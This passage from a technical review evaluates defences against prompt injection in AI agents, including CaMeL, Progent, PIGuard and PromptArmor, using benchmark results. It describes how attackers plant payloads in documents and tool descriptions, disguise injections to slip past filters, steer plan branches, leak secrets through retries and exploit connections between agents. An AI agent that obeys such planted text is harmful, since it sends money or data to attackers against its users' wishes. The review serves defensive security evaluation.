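*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known attempt to build such a guarantee into an agent. CaMeL uses two language models with different privileges. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to find the payment terms in a supplier's price list and email them to Priya in accounts.

1. A privileged model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no documents. It writes a short program that fetches the price list, extracts the payment terms and emails them to Priya.
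2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the price list as a variable, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. To extract the terms, the interpreter passes the price list to a quarantined model, which can return a value but cannot call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels, so the extracted terms still count as text from the supplier.
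5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. One policy might refuse to send bank details to anyone without permission to read them.

The attacker's paragraph contains instructions to look up the bank details and send a second email. The program includes neither step, and nothing in the price list can add one. At worst, the quarantined model returns the attacker's paragraph as the "payment terms", and Priya receives an email containing it.

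This property is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan runs. The policies also protect against misuse of the data passed to permitted calls, but only in the cases they cover.

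### Results and lost utility

CaMeL's developers reported that an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without CaMeL, and that no attack within their threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures and add that the agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL independently on three of AgentDojo's four environments, with CaMeL's own policies and with attacks fitted to the defence. The figures are percentages:

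| Model | Clean tasks completed, no defence | Clean tasks completed, CaMeL | Fitted attack success, no defence | Fitted attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Fitted attacks did no better than static ones against CaMeL, apart from a difference of about one case with Claude. This is expected from CaMeL's design, because its protection doesn't depend on how the payload is worded. By contrast, fitted attacks got past the detector PIGuard far more often than static ones did.

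The few successful attacks on CaMeL all came from the travel tasks. Using GPT-5.4-mini, static attacks succeeded in 7 of the 140 travel cases with CaMeL and 2 without it. That difference could be chance, but the successful attacks on CaMeL are a reminder that its guarantee doesn't cover everything AgentDojo counts as a successful attack.

CaMeL reduced the number of tasks that each model completed by between about a third and three fifths, a much larger loss than in the original results. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures in their own tests came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a tool result shows that one is needed, but CaMeL can take only the steps that its program already allows.

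*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require this, and they include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its attack success rate was also zero, but an agent that did nothing would get the same two scores.

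CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Those tests ran CaMeL without any security policies, so they measure the utility lost by fixing the plan in advance but not the utility lost by checking data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A buyer should therefore avoid combining a utility figure measured without policies with a security claim that depends on them.

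### Harm through permitted actions

Suppose the clerk says, "Pay this supplier's invoice." The privileged model writes a program that reads the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. An attacker who changes the account number on the invoice doesn't need to add a step to the program, because the agent will pay the attacker by following its plan exactly.

A policy can stop this by requiring the account number to come from the supplier register. It would also block payment to a supplier that really has changed banks, unless a person approves the new number. Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers can try to deceive the approver, and that people who receive many requests may stop reading them closely.

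Attackers can also influence which branch of a plan runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many situations in advance. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The researchers showed that misleading content on a web page could steer the agent down a branch that led to a malicious site. Policies are harder to write for these agents because a click at a given position might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

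Policies also miss harms that appear only across several calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL evaluates each policy when the agent calls a tool and has no language for stating rules about a whole run. A policy that checks only the amount of each payment would approve the split transfers that broke the simulated bank's rules.

Knowing where a value came from doesn't show that it is correct, either. *ConfGuard* (2026) makes this point about agents that plan machine maintenance. Its check compares each value with a physical model of the machine, and could run alongside a check on sources. If a trusted employee mistyped a number in the furniture maker's supplier register, that number would pass every check on its source.

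Finally, none of this protects the content of an answer, so a clerk could still act on false payment terms. CaMeL's developers state that they do not aim to prevent this kind of harm.

### When the labels or connections are wrong

The guarantee depends on correct labels, even for the harms that a policy names. Most systems treat everything the user types as trusted. If the clerk pastes the supplier's text into the request, the privileged model will treat the attacker's paragraph in it as part of the clerk's instructions.

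The interpreter can also fail to update a label. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only when an account balance is below some limit. If the balance is above it, the program skips that line and CaMeL leaves the variable labelled as public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL retries failed runs outside the code that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so unlimited retries could reveal the whole secret piece by piece.

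To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof covers the software that runs the agent, and any exception that treats untrusted data as trusted must appear explicitly in the program. Attacks on their agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. The two successful attacks illustrate that a theorem about information flow and a benchmark's definition of a successful attack can cover different things.

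A guarantee can also fail when developers connect several protected agents. Suppose three agents each run CaMeL: one reads the price list, a coordinator summarises it, and a third emails the summary. The coordinator puts the summary into its message to the email agent, which treats the message as a request from its user. The email agent therefore treats the attacker's paragraph as a trusted instruction, even though none of the three agents has broken its own rules.

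Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with GPT-5.2. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, if a hierarchy of two or more such agents has a tool that returns untrusted text, some user request will break the guarantee. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL, and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. The attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. When the researchers kept instructions and untrusted data in separate channels between agents, no attack succeeded.

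The 0.2% is a poor estimate of the risk from a determined attacker, because the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit the connection between agents. An attacker who knew about the connection could target it every time.

### Attackers who know the rules

According to Ma and colleagues, none of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked restricted the agent's actions from outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which does. It checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. The check is fixed, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent works. Untrusted text may therefore influence the rules even though every call is checked.

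The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a sample of AgentDojo tasks. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. One of the three environments had no successful attacks even without Progent. Excluding that environment, the averages are about 39% without Progent, 6% with it, and 4% with it under the adapted attack.

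This evidence is encouraging but weak. The researchers tried only one hand-written adaptation, which may have made the payload less persuasive to the agent. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools based on this kind of defence. Progent also lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

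Ma and colleagues used a stronger automated attacker and got a similar result. On GPT-4o-mini, static attacks against Progent succeeded 8.2% of the time and fitted attacks 7.7%. Against DRIFT, which uses a language model to judge instructions while the agent runs, fitted attacks succeeded more than twice as often as static ones on all five models, although the highest rate was 9%. Neither study tested an attacker with the resources that Nasr and colleagues assumed.

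### When the component result carries over

A guarantee about one layer holds for the whole agent only if every route to the harm passes through that layer, including routes that involve other agents or repeated attempts. The layer's rule has to forbid the harm in terms the layer can check, such as a tool, a recipient or the source of a value. It also has to rely on information that outsiders can't change, and the software has to apply the rule correctly.

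If the furniture maker meets these conditions, it can test the rule without a language model. The team can make test calls to registered and unregistered addresses through every tool that can reach the outside world, and check that the gate blocks the right ones. The results will hold for payloads that nobody has written yet, because the gate decides without reading the payload. The end-to-end rate of sending bank details to an unregistered address is then zero, whatever the miss rates of the search, the detector and the model.

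The test would not cover false summaries or payments of the wrong amount to a registered supplier, so the team would still need end-to-end attack tests for those. The team would also have to measure utility on the clerks' real tasks, including those where the next step depends on a document's contents.

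## Does a result hold for other entry points, attacker goals and repeated attempts?

For harms that no fixed rule covers, the furniture maker has to rely on attack tests. Each test fixes where the payload arrives, what the attacker wants the agent to do, and how many times the attacker can try. A real attacker chooses all three, so a low success rate is reassuring only if it stays low when they change.

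### The same payload in a tool's output or description

A tool can add text to the model's context through its description, which is there from the start, and through its output, which arrives only after the agent calls the tool. If an outside company supplies the tool, that company controls both.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, compared the two entry points using the same payload. They gave AgentDojo agents an extra tool controlled by the attacker and ran 6,830 attacks on 13 models across the four environments. The payload was a warning that the tool would produce corrupted output unless the assistant first completed a "synchronisation step", which was the attacker's goal.

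On average, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through the output and 31.5% through the description, but the rates varied widely between models. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate was 8.8% through the output and 74.6% through the description, while for GPT-4.1 it was 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description. None of the 403 attacks through the output succeeded against GPT-5.4, but 29.4% of those through the description did.

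Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order when the payload moved to the other entry point. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 39 pairs, so the ranking from one entry point barely predicts the ranking from the other (τ = 0.10). Gemini 3 Flash is in 11 of the reversed pairs, but 24 of the 66 pairs without it also reversed.

Part of the difference may arise because an agent that never calls the attacker's tool never sees a payload placed in that tool's output. The payload is also an instruction to do something before using the tool, which makes more sense in a tool description than in output that arrives after the call. Other payloads might produce different rankings.

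### How wrong is a test of one entry point?

Sakib and colleagues measured how much testing outputs alone would understate the risk. For each model in each environment, they subtracted the output rate from the higher of the output and description rates. The mean understatement was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4. Testing descriptions added little for most models, because they were about as vulnerable through the output, or more so. Gemini 3 Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) raised the mean, which was 2.1 points without them.

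A test of outputs would therefore be roughly right for most of these models and badly wrong for a few. The output scores did not identify those few, because the two models with the lowest output rates of all 13 also had the largest understatement.

Results from other environments helped predict which entry point was riskier for a given model. Sakib and colleagues used each model's results in three environments to predict its riskier entry point in the fourth, and were right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%). Always guessing that the output was riskier would have been right in 31 cases, with ties in another 3. Attacks through the predicted entry point succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for always using the output and 46.5% for always using the riskier entry point. The practical benefit is uncertain because the study covered only 13 models, and the 95% interval for the gain over always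 using the output runs from −1.5 to 18.2 points.

The prediction failed when it relied only on models from other companies. Attacks through the entry point chosen that way succeeded 30.5% of the time, less often than attacks that always used the output. Trying five attacks through both entry points and then using the more successful one worked much better. It closed 73% of the gap in success rate between always using the output and always using the riskier entry point.

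The entry point also affects which defences seem to work. Sakib and colleagues tested three defences on three models in the banking environment, with these results in percent:

| Defence | Attack success through output | Attack success through description | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 51.1 | 64.6 |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4 | 54.6 | 72.9 |
| Marking untrusted text | 17.4 | 53.9 | 68.8 |
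| Filtering the available tools | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

Repeating the request stopped over 40% of the attacks through outputs that would otherwise have succeeded, but it gave no protection against payloads in descriptions. A test of outputs alone would have missed this weakness. The filter stopped both kinds of attack by withholding tools from the model, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without the filter.

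In a small replication outside AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Flash was again more vulnerable through the description and GPT-4.1 through the output, but the result for Llama 3.3 70B reversed. In AgentDojo, 32% of attacks on Llama succeeded through the output and 5% through the description, compared with 25% and 75% in the replication. Each replication rate comes from only 40 runs in four simple scenarios. Still, the reversal is a reason not to treat the riskier entry point as a fixed property of a model. Similarly, DeepSeek's resistance to payloads in stored memory in one of Wang's scenarios did not carry over to another.

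Anthropic's own tests show a similar reversal. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attacks on two other Claude models, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, running with extended reasoning and no added safeguards. When the agents operated a computer through its screen, 0.82% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 2.25% on Sonnet 5. When they used a web browser, the rates were 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The attacks came from an automated tool in the first test and from professional testers in the second, so the setting may not be the only cause of the reversal.

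TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% against attacks typed into the chat and 3.77% against attacks hidden in content that an agent reads. On the hidden attacks, Sol did slightly worse than the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), but it was clearly the most robust of the three on a different set of hidden attacks in the Opus 5 system card.

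### Commands that stay close to the task

Many benchmark payloads contain commands unrelated to the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested commands that keep most of the task but change one part of it. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50.0. An unrelated command is to change the user's password, while a "near-target" command is to schedule the payment a day late or to pay 51.0.

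Gong and colleagues separated near-target commands with an incorrect target, such as the later date, from those with a harmful target, meaning concrete damage such as losing money, deleting data or revealing private information. Some outcomes fit both categories, so the two rates cannot be added.

The researchers tested seven models on language tasks, such as answering questions from a document, and on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They tried three commands of each type and counted a success if at least one worked. The table gives the percentage of cases with a success:

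| Model | Language: unrelated | Language: incorrect | Language: harmful | AgentDojo: unrelated | AgentDojo: incorrect | AgentDojo: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 12.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 8.3 |
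| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 |

Every model followed near-target commands more often than unrelated ones, including Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist injected instructions. The largest gaps were in code completion, where GPT-5.6 Sol never followed an unrelated command but produced an incorrect target in 56.6% of cases and a harmful one in 49.5%. One harmful command was to produce a line of code that would turn off a security check.

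Counting all incorrect outcomes gives a different estimate of risk from counting only harmful ones. On AgentDojo, Sol's rate was 32.4% for incorrect targets and 5.7% for harmful ones, so treating the first figure as the chance of compromise could overstate the risk. The rate for harmful targets was still more than twice the rate for unrelated commands. How much an incorrect outcome matters depends on the task. For example, a payment that goes out a day late might cost the furniture maker nothing or might incur a penalty.

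Unrelated commands badly understated the rates, but on language tasks they ranked the models fairly well, with a τ of 0.71 against the ranking by incorrect targets. On AgentDyn, the two rankings showed no relationship. Five of the seven models followed unrelated commands in 1% of AgentDyn cases or fewer, so they differed little on that measure, while their rates for incorrect targets ranged from 16.5% to 43.4%.

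These comparisons may exaggerate how much a real attacker would gain from near-target commands. Gong and colleagues generated the commands with knowledge of the user's request and a correct way to complete it. Someone who uploads a price list usually doesn't know what a clerk will ask about it, and an unrelated command requires less guesswork. The scoring on the agent benchmarks was also more lenient for near-target attacks. They counted as successful if the agent made the specified tool call with the right key arguments, even if the call didn't have its intended effect, while an unrelated attack had to achieve the attacker's goal in the environment.

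Other work also suggests that models which ignore blatant commands can be vulnerable to payloads that fit the task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that payloads claiming special authority often worked on a small Qwen model, but GPT-5 tended to ignore them. Those that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like ordinary documents or necessary steps in the task, such as a bill with instructions to split the payment into three transfers. The invoice that got past PIGuard in Ma and colleagues' tests worked in the same way.

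### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attack has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within 69 attempts and a 63% chance within 100. The overall chance rises because the attacker needs only one success, even though the model has not become any weaker.

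Gong and colleagues' results allow a small check of the formula. For incorrect targets on AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13.7% after one attempt and 32.4% after three. If the attempts were independent, the three-attempt rate would be 1 − 0.863³, or 35.7%, which is close to the observed rate. But the three attempts were different commands, each asking for a different error and run once. The 32.4% is therefore the chance that at least one of the errors occurs, not the chance that an attacker who wants a particular error will get it within three tries.

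Larger numbers of attempts reveal a bigger problem with the formula. The Opus 5 system card includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and several partners, with 1,130 attacks that human testers had developed in a competition. The card also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that gets 200 attempts at each scenario. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* provides another comparison. Its researchers attacked GPT-5 on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal, using four rounds of payload development and running each resulting payload six times. One method wrote payloads for each pair, and the other wrote general payloads for use on all of them. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of attempts:

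| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1 | 15 | 38 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5, Shade, coding | 0.56 | 200 | 67 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5, Shade, computer use | 0.54 | 200 | 66 | 7 |
| GPT-5, payloads for each pair | 4.5 | 24 | 67 | 14 |
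| GPT-5, general payloads | 4.7 | 24 | 69 | 30 |

The formula overestimates every result because some cases are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. With more attempts, an attacker would almost certainly succeed in that scenario but might never succeed in the other 13.

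Similar success rates per attempt can therefore mean very different risks. Opus 5 had almost the same rate in coding as in computer use, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The general payloads compromised about twice as many of GPT-5's task pairs as the specific ones, although the two methods had almost the same average success rate.

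### Forecasting many attempts from fewer

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a better way to make such forecasts for chatbot jailbreaks. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1. One of its parameters, α, controls how quickly the resistant requests give way. If ASR(n) is the share of requests with at least one success in n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

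ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α.

For example, suppose attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts each, and α is 0.4. By 1,000 attempts, the share that still resists falls from 40% to about 16%, so the success rate rises to about 84%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

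One attempt per request isn't enough for such a forecast, because it doesn't show how the chance of success varies between requests. It can also rank attacks incorrectly. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one jailbreak method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. The beta distribution may not fit results for agents, but recording several attempts per case would show whether it does.

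The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a set of stored jailbreak responses that looked like many attempts but were one attempt repeated. If a model always responds to the same input in the same way, running a payload 100 times gives no more information than running it once. To get a different response, an attacker would have to change the payload or wait until the user's task or the surrounding text changed.

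*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same formula to show that repetition also makes scoring errors more serious. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works has a 63% chance of being credited with at least one success in 100 attempts. A tester should therefore confirm that the recorded successes are real before accepting a high success rate over many attempts.

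### When a 1% success rate is dangerous

A 1% success rate may be tolerable if an attacker gets one chance and a failure exposes the attempt, but much less so if the attacker can upload new price lists every day. An attacker can also reach many agents with a single payload. If 1,000 agents read a web page whose payload works 1% of the time, about ten of them on average will do what the attacker wants.

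Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are targeting, and that repeated attempts raise their risk of detection. The effect of detection can be large. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker blocked for good. If the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

If p is 1%, an attacker who is never blocked will eventually succeed. The chance of success falls to about 50% if 1% of failures lead to a block, and to about 9% if 10% do. Investigating failed attacks could therefore reduce the furniture maker's risk as much as switching to a much more resistant model. This works only if the block lasts, because a supplier who can open a new account under another name can start again.

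## How well do end-to-end benchmarks stand for real compromise?

Comparing a component score with an end-to-end attack success rate is useful only if the end-to-end rate is accurate. It can be wrong because the benchmark's software scores runs incorrectly, or because its attacks differ from the ones the agent will face in use. Either problem can make a component score that predicts real compromise well appear to predict it poorly, or the reverse.

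### Four faults in one benchmark

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audits an unnamed benchmark for agents that work with email, files and a database. The paper describes four faults in the benchmark, none of which caused an error message or an obviously wrong result.

The first fault was in the code that plants payloads. Each test case had a free-text field for the payload's location, and the code planted the payload only if the field matched one of four exact phrases. In the furniture maker's case, if a test author wrote "supplier's price list" and the code expected another phrase, the price list would contain no attack, but the benchmark would still count the case as an attack attempt. In 39 of the 43 attack cases, the field didn't match and the agents saw the same default content instead, so according to Shaw the results mostly described one crude payload repeated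 dozens of times.

The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, whatever it did with the tool. Suppose the clerk asks for a supplier's order history, and a payload tells the agent to fetch bank details from the same database. Even if the agent ignores the payload and only looks up the orders, it has used the database tool, so the benchmark would record a successful attack. Shaw scored 258 recorded runs by tool name alone and found 56 successes (21.7%). Checking the tool's arguments as well left only 3 (1.2%), so the other 53 were false. The runs pool two models with and without defences, so neither percentage describes a particular agent.

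A third fault affected the measurement of utility. All the test cases used the same few emails and files and the same database table, and these often lacked something a task required. When an agent failed because a file didn't exist, the benchmark counted this as the defence blocking a legitimate task. Even agents without a defence had a high rate of these "false rejections", which should be impossible. An earlier report had concluded from such results that Gemma 4 12B could not use tools, but the model made valid tool calls on all ten of Shaw's simple test tasks. A Qwen coding model made none, and Shaw treats its security as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

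Finally, the benchmark saved only percentages and no record of what the agents had done, so nobody could have found the other three faults by reading its reports.

The largest correction was for Llama 3.1 8B, whose attack success rate fell from 62.8% in the original benchmark to 0 of 43 attacks in Shaw's corrected version. The agent still opened the content containing the payload in 41 of those attacks. Shaw attributes the earlier figure largely to the first two faults. But the two tests mostly used different payloads, so we can't tell how much each fault contributed or whether the model would still follow the crude payload. Zero successes in 43 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

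Shaw audited only one benchmark and did not measure how common these faults are in others. AgentDojo avoids the second fault by inspecting the environment after each run.

### Faults in better-known benchmarks

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports different problems in AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent. The problem with the largest effect was in Agent Security Bench, where the agent first picks a shortlist of tools for each step. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to the shortlist, even if the agent did not pick it, and counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose freely from the full set of tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

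The lower figure is a better estimate for an agent that selects its own tools from a large collection. It may be too low for a company that has installed an attacker's plugin and gives its agent only a few tools to choose from.

Agent Security Bench also has a weak test of utility. Its tools return fixed responses whatever arguments they receive, and a task counts as complete if the agent calls the right tools in any order. Some models, including a 70B Llama model, earned perfect scores by calling every available tool at every step. INJECAGENT doesn't measure utility.

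The researchers found errors in AgentDojo that make agents look less useful under attack than they are. Some payloads overwrite information that the task requires, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attacker. Another test checks that a colleague's inbox contains exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. Correcting such errors raised the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

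The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also revised AgentDojo. CAISI fixed various bugs, which it doesn't list, and added attacker goals that would do more damage. These include running a program from an untrusted address, sending out all of a user's cloud files, and emailing personalised phishing links to everyone the user is due to meet (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025).

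CAISI tested attacks with five different goals on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and they succeeded 57% of the time on average. That average gives equal weight to sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious script, which can give the attacker control of the user's computer. The script attack had a high success rate, while a more elaborate plan to steal and delete files and then demand a ransom had a low one. A company estimating its losses would need the rate for each goal.

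Several versions of AgentDojo are in use, so the "AgentDojo attack success rates" in two papers may come from different tests. A component score could appear to predict one rate and not the other only because the scoring was fixed between versions.

### A simple filter that scores zero

Even a correctly scored benchmark is a poor test of a forecast if its attacks are too weak to separate good defences from bad ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed this with the Sanitizer, a language model that reads the user's request and each tool result, then rewrites the result without any suspected injection. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against a GPT-4o agent 57.7% of the time without the Sanitizer and never with it.

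PromptArmor, the detector that deletes injected text, had done almost as well on AgentDojo, with a published rate of 0.47%. A buyer comparing these two scores would have had little reason to prefer either defense.

The researchers then attacked both defences in AgentDojo's simulated chat service, moving on to a stronger method only when the previous one had failed. They began with an existing AgentDojo attack. Next they tried seven templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy background information, sometimes next to an obvious fake attack that draws the filter's attention. Finally, a language model that knew about the defence rewrote the payload over ten rounds. The figures are percentages of all cases:

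| Defence | Existing attack | Added by disguised templates | Added by adaptive attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0 | 64.0 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Sanitizer | 0.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30.0 |

On the original benchmark, the two defences were within half a percentage point of each other, but the stronger attacks separated them by 45 points. These totals count a case as compromised if any of several attempts worked, so they aren't comparable with rates for a single attempt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed both the Sanitizer and the templates, and tested them in only one environment, which may have favoured their defence. Still, the stronger attacks compromised 30% of cases with the Sanitizer, which shows that its earlier rate of zero depended on weak attacks.

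PromptArmor's developers used an automated search that succeeded in only 0.34% of cases. It probably missed the kind of disguise that these templates use.

CAISI saw a similar jump in attack success when it worked with the UK AI Security Institute on new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so they weren't exploiting a quirk of the office tasks.

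### Attacks that failed and attacks that never arrived

A bug caused Shaw's undelivered payloads, but payloads can also go undelivered when the software works as intended. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns ordinary tests of agents' abilities into tests of prompt injection. The tool records an agent doing a task, picks a place in the outside text that the agent read, and develops a payload for that place over up to 12 rounds. The researchers then rerun the task with a defence. If the defended agent takes a different path, it may never open the text that contains the payload.

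They therefore report two rates. The net rate divides the number of successes by all attacks, while the effective rate leaves out attacks that are known not to have reached the planned place. The table gives some of their results for AppWorld (a personal assistant with nine simulated apps), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line):

| Defence and test | All attacks | Not known to have missed | Successes | Net rate | Effective rate |
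|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, AppWorld | 48 | 41 | 24 | 50% | 59% |
| Meta-SecAlign, AppWorld | 48 | 4 | 1 | 2% | 25% |
| Meta-SecAlign, VitaBench | 85 | 28 | 10 | 12% | 36% |
| CaMeL, AppWorld | 48 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| CaMeL, Terminal-Bench | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

This test barely measured how well Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, resists them on AppWorld. Its net rate makes it look almost immune, but 44 of the 48 attacks never reached it. The version tested was small and scored only 23% on the same tasks with no attack present, so it often didn't get as far as the payload. Its effective rate of 25% is hardly more informative, since one success in four attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

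CaMeL's zero on Terminal-Bench is not evidence of resistance, because no attack reached its intended location and the agent completed no tasks. On AppWorld, 20 attacks may have arrived, but the software connecting CaMeL to the test sometimes passed on the original tool result instead of the altered one. Evidence for CaMeL therefore has to come from its design and from tests that delivered their payloads.

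As with Rashidi's counts of payloads that the agent reached, the net rate describes payloads in fixed positions, while the effective rate is a better guide to the risk from an attacker who can watch a similar agent and put the payload where that agent looks.

Like *INJECAGENT*, MetaPI usually counts a request for the harmful call as a success, even if the call never runs.

### Do benchmarks agree about defences?

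If several sound benchmarks gave similar results, a developer could reasonably expect the results to hold elsewhere too. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the same defences on four benchmarks, each time with GPT-4o as the agent. One of the four was τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, to which they had added attacks. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Defence | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | *INJECAGENT* | τ-bench |
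|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 68.8 | 8.3 | 56.1 |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8 | 69.1 | 1.0 | 52.7 |
| Marking untrusted text | 41.7 | 71.2 | 5.1 | 52.6 |
| Injection detector | 8.0 | – | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Sanitizer | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The Sanitizer had the lowest attack success rate on every benchmark, or tied for it, so a large advantage can survive a change of test. Smaller advantages often don't, as when repeating the user's request halved the rate on AgentDojo but made little or no difference on Agent Security Bench and τ-bench. The level of risk doesn't carry over either, since the same undefended model had rates from 8.3% to 68.8% depending on the benchmark. With the detector, the rate on τ-bench was zero, but the agent completed only 7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 52% without it.

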